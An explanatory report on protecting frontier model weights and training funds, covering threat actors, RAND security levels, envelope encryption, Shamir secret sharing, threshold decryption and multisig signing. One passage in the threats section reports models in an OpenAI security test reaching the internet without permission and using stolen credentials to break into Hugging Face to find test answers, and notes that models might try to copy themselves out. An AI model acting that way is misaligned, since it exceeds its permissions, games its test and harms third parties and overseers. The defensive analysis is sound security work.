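# Access control and key management for frontier model weights and training funds

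## What has to be protected, and from whom?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by using thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months, to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until they yield useful predictions. The finished file of weights is worth stealing, and so is the money a developer has set aside for a training run, most of which goes on computing power. Access control covers the rules and systems that determine who may open the file or spend the money. Many of those systems rely on keys, which are secret numbers, and key management is the work of creating, storing, using and destroying them.

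### Weights as files

Running a trained model takes the weights, suitable chips and a description of the architecture, which is how the model's layers fit together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concludes that keeping the architecture secret offers little protection. Many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

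A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model, but this costs little compared with training, which the thief doesn't have to pay for. RAND cited figures of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a finished model. A developer can also monitor and block customers who use a model through its own servers, but it can't do this with a copy on someone else's machines. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) added that anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training.

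Openly published models show what others can do once they have the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling access to it. The model's deployment guidance recommends at least 64 AI accelerators working together, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. A company, a government or a criminal with a cloud account can get that many.

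The size of the file follows from a multiplication: the number of weights (also called parameters) times the storage each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, comes to

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Developers often store weights more compactly than that. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, reports that Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with one trillion parameters, takes up 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The published files total 1.56 terabytes, probably because the storage format adds overhead and some parts are held at higher precision.

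Two terabytes fit on a portable drive and cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. A thief may not need all of it. RAND advised defenders to assume that an attacker will copy only four bits of each weight, because models compressed this way still perform decently. It also warned that for some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Half a terabyte is still a lot of data to move out of a building unnoticed, so some proposals cap how fast data can leave.

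### Keys, signatures and permissions

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The method is public, and only the key is secret. A modern key is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, which allows too many possible values for anyone to guess the right one. Encrypting two terabytes of data therefore reduces what has to be guarded to 32 bytes.

Encrypting the weights is worthwhile because a 32-byte key is far easier to lock away than two terabytes of data, but the key is also far easier to steal. RAND noted that many experts think it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights through a side channel, such as the faint electrical or radio signals a computer gives off. A key is small enough to leak that way, and researchers have extracted keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. A leaked key exposes every copy of the data it protects. For example,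 DVD copy protection became permanently useless after a decryption key leaked.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular message, which is usually what matters for payments. It does not hide the message. The signer has a pair of linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. To sign a payment order, software computes a short fingerprint of the order and combines it with the private key to produce a number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that this number matches both the order and the signer. If somebody changes the amount or the payee afterwards, the check fails.

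Large systems rarely encrypt a big file under their most important key. They use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key encrypts the weights. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key, and the encrypted data key can then sit next to the encrypted weights without harm. The wrapping key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. When a server needs the weights, the steps run as follows:

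1. The server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM and asks for its decryption.
2. The system in charge of the HSM checks who is asking and whether the rules permit it, and logs the request.
3. The HSM decrypts the data key with the wrapping key and returns it over a protected connection.
4. The server uses the data key to decrypt the weights in its memory.

The arrangement puts the decision to release the weights in one place, where a developer can require several approvals and keep a record. It also makes the wrapping key quick to change, since the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the two terabytes of weights. But after step 4 the server holds readable weights, and the HSM can't control what happens to them. Changing the wrapping key also doesn't help if somebody has already copied the data key. The developer then has to re-encrypt the weights with a new data key,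 and the thief can still decrypt any old copy they have.

Step 2 contains two questions that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who a user is, for example with a password or a small hardware token, and authorization determines what that user may do. An accountant who logs in correctly has been authenticated but should not be authorized to open the weights.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), drawing on earlier reporting by Bloomberg, describes an incident from April 2026. A handful of people in a private chat group reportedly used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to some 40 companies. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. The account does not suggest that they copied the model's weights. If the account is right, a genuine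 contractor's access and a good guess let the group use a model it was not meant to reach, which looks more like a failure of authorization than of authentication.

### How weights differ from money

Someone who steals weights copies them and leaves the original in place. The model keeps running as usual, so the developer may never find out unless monitoring catches the transfer. RAND observed that most well-resourced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Discovery would not undo the loss, because the thief can make more copies for the price of the disks. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concerned a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

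Money can only be in one place at a time, so a theft lowers the account's balance. A ledger also records the transfer, whether it is a bank's private ledger or a cryptocurrency's public one. This gives the victim a brief chance to respond. A bank can sometimes stop or reverse a payment that it catches early, and the issuers of some dollar-backed digital tokens can freeze them. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in this way, although an exchange may block a thief who tries to cash out there.

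Weights most need secrecy, while funds most need correct authorization. A single decryption in the wrong place is enough to expose the weights, even if everyone involved approved it. A stranger who learns a training fund's balance does little damage. The serious harm comes when an unauthorized person issues a valid payment order or an authorized person approves a payment to the wrong payee. Still, the private key that signs payments must stay secret, and a developer must also authorize each use of the weights and guard them against tampering.

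An owner of funds can also limit a loss in advance by keeping one month's computing bill in the working account and the rest somewhere harder to reach. The owner of a model can't similarly expose only a month's worth of weights. A large payment can usually wait a day while three people review it, but a model that serves customers has to stay decrypted in memory around the clock. RAND treated this need for constant availability as one of the main obstacles to isolating weights.

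Keys can also be lost, and the loss can be worse for funds than for weights. A developer that loses every copy of the key to its only copies of the weights has lost the model and must pay to train it again. A company that loses its banking credentials can regain access through the bank, but if it loses the only key to a cryptocurrency account, it cannot recover the money.

### Who might take them

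Outside thieves are the most familiar threat, and many of their tools are cheap. RAND found a $400-a-month criminal phishing service that could defeat common two-step logins. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, stole sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. Thieves use the same methods to steal money. One ring stole $400 million in cryptocurrency by hijacking its victims' phone numbers. Attackers posing as night cleaners planted keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank's London office to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

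Insiders already have access that outsiders must gain. Thiergart cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Some insiders act out of greed or anger, some because of threats to themselves or their families, and some without knowing whom they are helping. RAND emphasized this last group because people tend to assume that a loyal employee will turn a spy away. But a recruiter can hide being a spy and appeal to an employee's worry that AI is moving too fast or that the company is too secretive, claiming that the employee's help will address it. Finance staff could be deceived by an urgent invoice that appears to come from a known supplier.

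Leaders are harder to guard against, since they may not have to break any rule that the computers enforce. RAND's list of attacks includes "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly cooperate, perhaps for payment, and attacks in which an investor uses financial leverage to get access. A chief executive who orders an administrator to copy the weights, or a finance chief who redirects a training budget, leaves a log full of authentic approvals. Ordinary security systems are designed to permit whatever management approves. Only a rule that management cannot waive on its own helps here, which is the best argument for dividing control over keys.

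States can do all of this at once and over years, and they have means that no criminal has. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but RAND warned that companies would find defence significantly harder where intelligence services use state power on their own soil. States also steal money as well as secrets. Fortune reported in May 2026 that North Korean operatives had taken $2 billion in the previous year.

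The newest entry on the list is the AI agent, a model that acts through software tools and may have network access. Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider, one that might try to copy itself out of the data centre. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models undergoing an internal security test had reached the internet without permission and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved after the breach. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Hugging Face had already attributed the entire intrusion to an autonomous agent. The models were looking for the answers to their test and took no weights or money. But an agent that can find and use stray credentials can do the same with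 stray keys, so its permissions should be treated with as much suspicion as a new contractor's.

### RAND's attacks and security levels

People who discuss the security of AI models now tend to do so in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

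- running unauthorized code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes into data or networks
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted staff

The researchers required some evidence for each entry, in most cases a real attack on some other kind of computer system.

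They then defined five classes of attacker by the size of a single operation, and matched each to a security level (SL). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, repeats the full definitions.

| Level | Whom the system should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
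| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer resources and real access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

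A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers or most of their efforts. The wording is weaker for SL5, the top level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers' efforts.

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against an attack generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the attacks scored as realistic only for the two strongest classes, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

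The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, so the levels should not be read as measurements. Experts disagreed sharply about the highest levels of security. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It has since set out Level 3 controls in more detail, and a draft standard for Level 5 exists. The scheme did give people a short way to say which attackers a system is secure against. In 2025, Thiergart could tell an audience that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (a personal estimate, without published evidence) and expect them to understand.

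### Which attacks key management can stop

Key management works best against the theft of stored data. RAND gives the example of a stolen laptop that held records on 17.5 million American veterans and service members. A thief cannot read such records if they are strongly encrypted and the key is kept elsewhere. The same is true of data on a lost backup or a tapped cable. But this protects only the copies that someone has encrypted, and RAND worried about forgotten ones, such as intermediate files from training or a researcher's temporary copy, which key policies don't help anyone find.

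Requiring several people to act before a key works can raise the number of people an attacker has to corrupt. If any three of five holders must act, bribing one engineer or stealing one password is no longer enough. This matters especially for "break glass" access, which is meant for emergencies. RAND's experts described otherwise well-defended systems in which a few individuals, sometimes in legal or compliance departments, could reach every relevant encryption key. Requiring several holders for emergency access removes this weakness, provided nobody builds a way around it. RAND's SL5 goes further and rules out any alternative means of retrieving a key, which means a lost key cannot be recovered.

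An attacker who steals a key must still use it to gain access. In one attack on Microsoft's email service, intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens and got into the accounts of dozens of organisations. A hardware security module (HSM) makes keys much harder to copy, though RAND lists drilling, freezing and electromagnetic probing among the ways a skilled state might break into one. More often, an attacker would instead take control of a computer that has permission to use the key and send the HSM requests that look normal.

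Keys do almost nothing against several other attacks. Malicious code on a server that has already decrypted the weights can read them, whether it arrived through a software flaw or inside a supplier's product. A customer can ask a model many questions and train an imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation, without access to the weights. Researchers have also recovered part of the weights of some OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Keys do little to protect research ideas either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable training method can leak in a brief conversation, although the thief still needs chips and talent to profit from it.

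The remaining gap is the key holders themselves. If enough of them approve a harmful decryption or payment, the system will carry it out as designed, whether they were bribed, deceived about what they were approving, or threatened with violence.

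## How can a key be split so that no one person can use it?

A developer can give two people joint control over a key in two ways. It can keep the key in one system that requires a second person's approval, or it can divide the key so that neither person holds all of it. The two arrangements look the same in ordinary use, but only dividing the key protects against someone who controls the approval software and wants to act alone.

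### Approval rules and split knowledge

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) calls the approval approach "two-party control". No employee has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs to get in must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The post compares this to a vault that takes two people with two keys, which slightly overstates the protection. The vault can't be opened without both keys, whereas approval software can use its key at any moment and requires a second person only because it is configured to. An administrator of that software may be able to lower the required number of approvals to one, approve their own request from a second account, or copy the key out of a backup, so the protection depends on how well administrators are themselves controlled.

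Split knowledge divides a key into shares so that no one, including administrators, holds the whole key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *split knowledge* requires that if it takes k shares to construct a key, any k − 1 of them give no information about it, except possibly its length. An administrator who rewrites every rule in the company's software therefore still doesn't have the key.

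*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for RAND's top security level, calls for two authorized people to approve sensitive operations, especially those on the most dangerous models and the keys that protect them. The draft would let a developer enforce this with either split knowledge or an approval workflow. But a Level 5 system should withstand states that can recruit an administrator, and the two options give very different protection against such an attacker.

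Approval software can refuse a request that arrives at 3 a.m., cut off access after an hour and record who asked. Splitting a key can't do this, because the shares work for any purpose once enough of them are combined. The payment-card industry's security rules, which Securitm reproduces, require both split knowledge and "dual control" when staff handle unencrypted keys by hand. Under dual control, at least two people must authenticate before anyone uses the key.

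### Why cutting up a key is not enough

The crudest way to split a key is to cut it into pieces, but each piece then reveals part of the key. If four people each hold a quarter of a 256-bit key, any three of them know 192 bits and have to guess only 64. That leaves about 18 billion billion possibilities, which a well-funded attacker can search. The payment-card rules, in the copy on myctrl.tools, do not accept a key that is simply split into two parts.

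*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a NIST report (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), gives a better method for three holders who must all agree. It uses exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. Two holders get random strings, and the third gets the XOR of both strings and the key. For the four-bit key 1011 and the random strings 0110 and 1100, the third share is 0001. XORing all three shares gives back 1011. Any two shares fit every possible key equally well, because the missing share could be any string.

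If a scheme requires every share, any holder can block use of the key, either deliberately or by losing a share. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the academic society for cryptographers, held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the decryption key. All three had to take part so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his part. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association had to void the result. The voting had run for a month and was to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*.

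The association decided to rerun the election with a key that any two of the three trustees could use. This tolerates one lost share, but a commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that it also lets two trustees collude, which the original key was meant to prevent. A 3-of-5 key would still have prevented this and tolerated two lost shares.

### Shamir's secret sharing

The standard method for splitting a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five that must stay locked out. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each of them one number.

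It relies on a fact from school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line, any two holders can draw the line and find the secret. For a threshold of three, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a threshold of m uses a polynomial of degree m − 1. The procedure for an m-of-n key runs as follows:

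1. The person who sets up the key, called the dealer, picks a prime number p larger than both the secret and the number of holders. All arithmetic is modulo p, which means that only the remainder after division by p counts.
2. The dealer picks m − 1 random numbers between 0 and p − 1 and uses them as the coefficients of f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … , where s is the secret.
3. Holder number i receives the share (i, f(i)). Nobody receives f(0), because that is the secret.
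4. The dealer erases the polynomial and the secret.
5. To recover the secret, any m holders pool their points, work out the one polynomial that passes through them, and calculate f(0).

For example, a 2-of-3 key could have the secret 7, the prime 17 and a random slope of 4, so that f(x) = 7 + 4x modulo 17. The shares are then (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 2). The last share ends in 2 because 7 + 4 × 3 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17.

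Suppose holder 2 is on holiday and the other two need the secret. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value goes from 11 to 2, a change of −9, or 8 modulo 17. That change is over two steps, so the slope is 4. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 11 − 4 = 7.

As a shortcut, software usually multiplies each share by a weight that depends only on who takes part, and adds the results. For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 10 and 8. The sum is 10 × 11 + 8 × 2 = 126, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

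Suppose a thief has only the share (1, 11). The secret could be 0 if the slope is 11, 7 if the slope is 4, or 16 if the slope is 12. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so the thief knows no more about the secret than before the theft. The same argument covers any threshold. A guess at the secret is a point, (0, s), so m − 1 stolen shares plus a guess make m points, and exactly one polynomial passes through them. Every guess therefore fits the stolen shares equally well. A faster computer, even a quantum one, doesn't help the thief, because the stolen shares contain no information about the secret.

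The proof depends on details that a programmer could get wrong. In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, a thief with a share of 11 at x = 1 would know that the secret is below 11. Working modulo a prime prevents this. The slope must also be allowed to be zero. If software rejected zero as not random enough, the thief could rule out 11 as the secret.

Each share is as large as the secret. Splitting two terabytes of weights among five holders this way would produce ten terabytes of shares, while splitting the 32-byte key that protects them produces about 160 bytes. Shamir also showed how to give some people more authority by giving them more shares. In a company where signing a cheque takes three shares, the president could hold three, each vice-president two and other executives one. The president could then act alone, so a developer that wants to guard against its own leaders has to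 do without this feature.

### When the key comes back together

Shamir imagined each executive carrying a magnetic card with one share of the company's secret key. A signing machine could use any three cards to rebuild the key, sign a cheque and then destroy the rebuilt key. The machine contains no secrets between uses, so nobody has to guard it against inspection.

However, the machine has the whole key while it signs. An intruder who has tampered with its software can save a copy of the key and no longer need the shares. A thief may also be able to steal the key without changing the software. Brandão and colleagues describe software flaws, such as the Heartbleed bug, that let attackers read keys from a computer's private memory, and "cold-boot" attacks that recover keys from memory chips seconds or even minutes after someone removes them.

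A developer can accept this risk if it rebuilds the key rarely, for example to recover a backup, and does so on a machine that has never been connected to a network. The arrangement is poorly suited to a key that decrypts the weights every time a group of servers restarts.

Threshold decryption lets key holders decrypt a message without reassembling the key. Each holder's device keeps its own share, applies it to the encrypted message, and sends back only a partial result. Combining enough of these results, such as any two in a 2-of-3 scheme, decrypts the message.

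In ElGamal encryption, an established public-key method, a number travels alongside each encrypted message. To read the message, the recipient raises this number to the power of the secret key, modulo a large prime, and uses the result to unmask the text. Take 8 as the number, 103 as the prime and 7 as the secret key. Somebody with the whole key would compute 8⁷, which is 72 modulo 103. Holders 1 and 3, whose shares are 11 and 2, can get to 72 without it:

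1. Holder 1 computes 8¹¹ = 23 and sends 23.
2. Holder 3 computes 8² = 64 and sends 64.
3. Whoever needs the message combines the two, with the same weights as before: 23¹⁰ × 64⁸ = 72.

This works because multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents. The exponents add up to 11 × 10 + 2 × 8 = 126. Modulo 103, the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, so 8¹²⁶ is the same as 8⁷. Anyone could work backwards from 23 to the share 11 because these numbers are small, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a useful amount of time with the far larger numbers in real systems.

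Many wrapping keys are for AES, a standard cipher that lacks such convenient algebra. People holding shares of an AES key can still decrypt jointly through secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a function of their combined inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. This usually requires more computing and more messages between the devices.

For model weights, the natural key to split is the wrapping key. With threshold decryption, nobody ever holds the whole wrapping key, and a quorum must take part each time the data key is released. The server that requests the data key still receives all of it and can decrypt the weights, as it would without the split.

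Servers can hold the shares instead of people, one share each, and supply them for a routine restart within seconds, even when too few staff are awake to form a quorum. If each server has a different administrator and applies its own approval rules, this also fixes the weakness of approval software, because an administrator who bypasses the rules on one server gets only one share.

### Creating, checking and refreshing shares

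Somebody still has to create the key. A dishonest dealer in Shamir's scheme can keep the secret, or calculate f(4) and slip an extra share to a friend. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder deals out shares of a random secret of their own, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. The real key is the sum of all the secrets, which nobody calculates. Here is how three holders could produce the same 2-of-3 key, with all numbers modulo 17:

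| Who deals | Private polynomial | To holder 1 | To holder 2 | To holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Holder 2 | 9 + 5x | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Holder 3 | 12 + 14x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 + 4x | 11 | 15 | 2 |

The bottom row contains the same shares as before, 11, 15 and 2. The key is 3 + 9 + 12 = 24, or 7 modulo 17, but each holder knows only their own polynomial and the numbers in their own column. To create the matching public key, each holder raises 8 to the power of their own secret, modulo 103, and announces the result. The product of the three results, modulo 103, is the public key, 8⁷ = 72. Anyone can use it to encrypt data, although the private key has never existed in one place.

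A bad share can also ruin a recovery. If a dealer hands out a number that doesn't lie on the polynomial, the holder may not find out until recovery fails years later. A holder can also submit a wrong number on purpose. If holder 3 hands in 5 instead of 2, the calculation gives 10 × 11 + 8 × 5 = 150, or 14 modulo 17. This key is wrong, and no one can tell from it who was at fault.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check that the dealer gave them a valid share. In one common version, the dealer publishes a fixed number raised to each coefficient. Using 8 as that number and working modulo 103, the published values here are 8⁷ = 72 and 8⁴ = 79. Holder 3, whose share is 2, checks whether 8² equals 72 × 79³. Both sides come to 64, so the share is valid. A share of 5 would fail. CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography I* explains that the check doesn't reveal the secret. Holders should also compare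 the published values they received, to make sure the dealer gave everyone the same ones.

A thief could collect shares one at a time as they leak. Refreshing guards against this by replacing every share without changing the key. The holders add a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. Adding 5x to the example turns 7 + 4x into 7 + 9x, and the shares 11, 15 and 2 become 16, 8 and 0. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would calculate 10 × 11 + 8 × 0 = 110, or 8 modulo 17, which is the wrong key. Brandão and colleagues note that in suitable schemes the holders can refresh their shares without a dealer and without rebuilding the key, and can also change the threshold or the number of holders.

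Refreshing works only if holders destroy their old shares. The key itself stays the same, so three former holders of a 3-of-5 key who kept shares from the same period can still rebuild it. Forgotten backups of the holders' devices pose the same problem. Shamir counts a departing executive's share as deleted only when even the executive can no longer reach it. A developer that can't be sure the old shares are gone needs a new wrapping key, and a new data key too if the encrypted copy of the old one may have leaked.

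### NIST's work on threshold cryptography in 2026

Splitting a key for storage is well understood, and international standards cover parts of it. Methods for computing jointly with the shares are less settled. NIST made the case for standardizing them in the 2019 report by Brandão and colleagues, and released a final call for submissions on 20 January 2026.

*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks teams of cryptographers for detailed specifications, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. Each threshold scheme must come with a proof that it stays secure when some participants actively cheat. The teams must also argue that it resists an attacker who decides whom to corrupt as the protocol runs, and discuss ways to recover from a breach, such as refreshing the shares. The call will first produce a public collection of reference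 material. NIST will then assess the submissions in a report, which Brandão and Peralta expected around 2027. The report may recommend further steps, so a standard is probably still years away.

NIST's call set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions, but in late November, after that date had passed, NIST's status page still listed the deadlines as awaiting confirmation. Teams have filed 60 written previews of their planned submissions over three rounds. About two-thirds of these cover signatures, which matter more for payments than for weights. Only two, both from the third round, are in the category for public-key encryption methods that NIST specifies, and only three are in the category that includes AES. A developer that wants threshold decryption today can find working designs, but it has to judge them without a NIST standard.

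A sufficiently large quantum computer could work backwards from a partial result such as 23 to the share behind it. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption methods by 2035, and Brandão and Peralta warn that this will also rule out threshold versions of these methods used on their own. They would still permit hybrids, which run a vulnerable method alongside a resistant one and stay secure as long as either is unbroken.

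### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold makes a key harder to steal but easier to lose. Shamir suggested having one fewer holder than twice the threshold, as in 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-9. The holders of a 3-of-5 key can still use it after losing any two shares, and a thief who steals only two can't use it.

Suppose that, over some period, an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder of a 3-of-5 key, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The rate is only an illustration. The attacker gets the key by obtaining three, four or five shares:

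- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The total is about 0.116%, roughly 1/43 of the risk with a single holder.

To calculate availability, suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the developer needs the key. The quorum fails if three or more are missing. The same sum, with 0.10 in place of 0.05, puts the chance of failure at 0.00856, or 0.86%. The table repeats both calculations for other arrangements.

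| Arrangement | Attacker gets the key | Quorum fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.013% | 27% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

The 3-of-3 row is the arrangement used in the cryptographers' election, where rigging the result is very hard but losing a single share locks it. The 2-of-5 row shows that splitting a key can make theft more likely. Five ordinary laptops with a threshold of two have a 2.3% chance of the key being stolen, which is worse than a single key in a vault with a 1% chance. Brandão and colleagues explain that every share is one more thing to attack, and with a low threshold this can outweigh the benefit of splitting the key.

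A stolen share stays useful until the next refresh, so the risk also depends on how often shares are refreshed. If the 5% is an annual rate and nobody refreshes the shares, each holder has a 23% chance of compromise within five years, and the chance that the attacker gets a 3-of-5 key rises to 8%. Refreshing every year reduces that chance to about 0.6% over the same period. This assumes that the developer also removes intruders from the holders' devices at each refresh, because an intruder who is still inside will read the new share.

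All these numbers assume that the holders fail independently, which is the assumption most likely to make them misleading. If all five use the same model of security device, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it that exposes every share, the risk for the 3-of-5 key is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the earlier figure. Moving to 5-of-9 would cut the risk by a factor of about 35 if the holders were independent, but with the shared flaw the risk falls only from 1.1% to 1.0%. No choice of m and n can bring it below the 1% chance of the shared flaw.

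A common employer can have the same effect if one manager can pressure every holder. Shared risks also set a minimum failure rate for the quorum. If a single fire or court order has a 1% chance of putting all five holders out of reach, the 3-of-5 quorum fails about 1.8% of the time instead of 0.86%.

The damage depends on how many holders share the weakness. If only two of the five use the flawed device, the flaw gives the attacker two shares, and the attacker still needs a third. The overall risk is then about 0.26%. For a 3-of-5 key, no device model, employer, building or software supplier should account for more than two holders. This limit also protects against loss, because the key still works with two shares missing but not with three.

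Thiergart and colleagues apply this thinking to network encryption. Their draft would require every connection between secure facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. The NIST guidance they build on warns that using more kinds of equipment adds complexity and creates more chances to configure something wrongly. Some shared weaknesses are also hard to spot from a list of holders. Five people at five companies may all run the same key-management app, in which case one malicious update would reach all five.

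## How can a group jointly approve payments for a training run?

A bank or digital ledger pays out when it receives an order with a valid signature, so a group that wants joint control over training funds must control how payment orders are signed. Multi-party signing offers two ways to do this. In a multisig account, each holder signs with a separate key, and the account pays only once it has enough signatures. With a threshold signature, the holders have shares of a single key and use them to compute one signature together, without ever assembling the key.

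### Multisig

Bittensor's *Multisig wallets*, a guide for users of a cryptocurrency network that rewards people for supplying AI services, describes a typical multisig account. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol run one with a threshold of two:

1. Alice submits a payment order and signs it with her own key. The network records a fingerprint of the order and holds a small deposit from her.
2. Bob looks up the pending order, reads the amount and the payee, and signs an identical order. If his order differs in any detail, the fingerprints won't match and the network won't count his signature.
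3. Bob's signature brings the count to two, so the network makes the payment and returns Alice's deposit.

No single key controls the whole account. A thief who steals Alice's key can submit an order but can't complete it, and Bob and Carol can see the pending order before any money moves. Bittensor counts this warning as half the value of a multisig, but it only works if somebody checks the list of pending orders.

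Bittensor's software calculates a multisig account's address from its list of members and approval threshold, so if a member leaves, the others normally have to create a new account and move the money to it. Other multisigs, such as the Safe program on the Ethereum network, keep an editable list of members, so the address stays the same. This is more convenient, but it also means an attacker can trick a quorum into adding the attacker's keys to the list.

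### FROST, a threshold signature

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies a method for computing a signature from key shares. It represents the consensus of a cryptography research group but is not a formal internet standard. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, an established type, so a system that accepts the same type of Schnorr signature from one person will also accept it from a FROST group.

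A single signer with the key 7 would first pick a random one-time number, called a nonce, and publish 8 raised to the power of that nonce. A hash function, which turns any data into a number that nobody can control, then converts the published value, the public key and the payment order into a second number, called the challenge. The signer answers with nonce + challenge × key. Anyone can check the answer, but nobody can work out the key from it without knowing the nonce.

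FROST divides this answer among the holders. This example uses the earlier 2-of-3 key, with shares 11, 15 and 2 and public key 72. Holder 2 is still on holiday, so holders 1 and 3 sign. A coordinator, who needs no secret information, passes messages between them. Powers of 8 are calculated modulo 103, and everything else is calculated modulo 17.

In the first round, the signers commit to their nonces:

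1. Each signer draws two nonces and keeps them secret. Holder 1 draws 3 and 5, and holder 3 draws 6 and 2.
2. Each signer sends the coordinator 8 raised to each nonce. Holder 1 sends 100 and 14, and holder 3 sends 9 and 64. These are the nonce commitments.

In the second round, they sign:

3. The coordinator sends both signers the payment order and the full list of commitments.
4. Each signer's device hashes the public key, the order, the list and a holder's number to get that holder's binding factor. Suppose the factors are 4 for holder 1 and 9 for holder 3.
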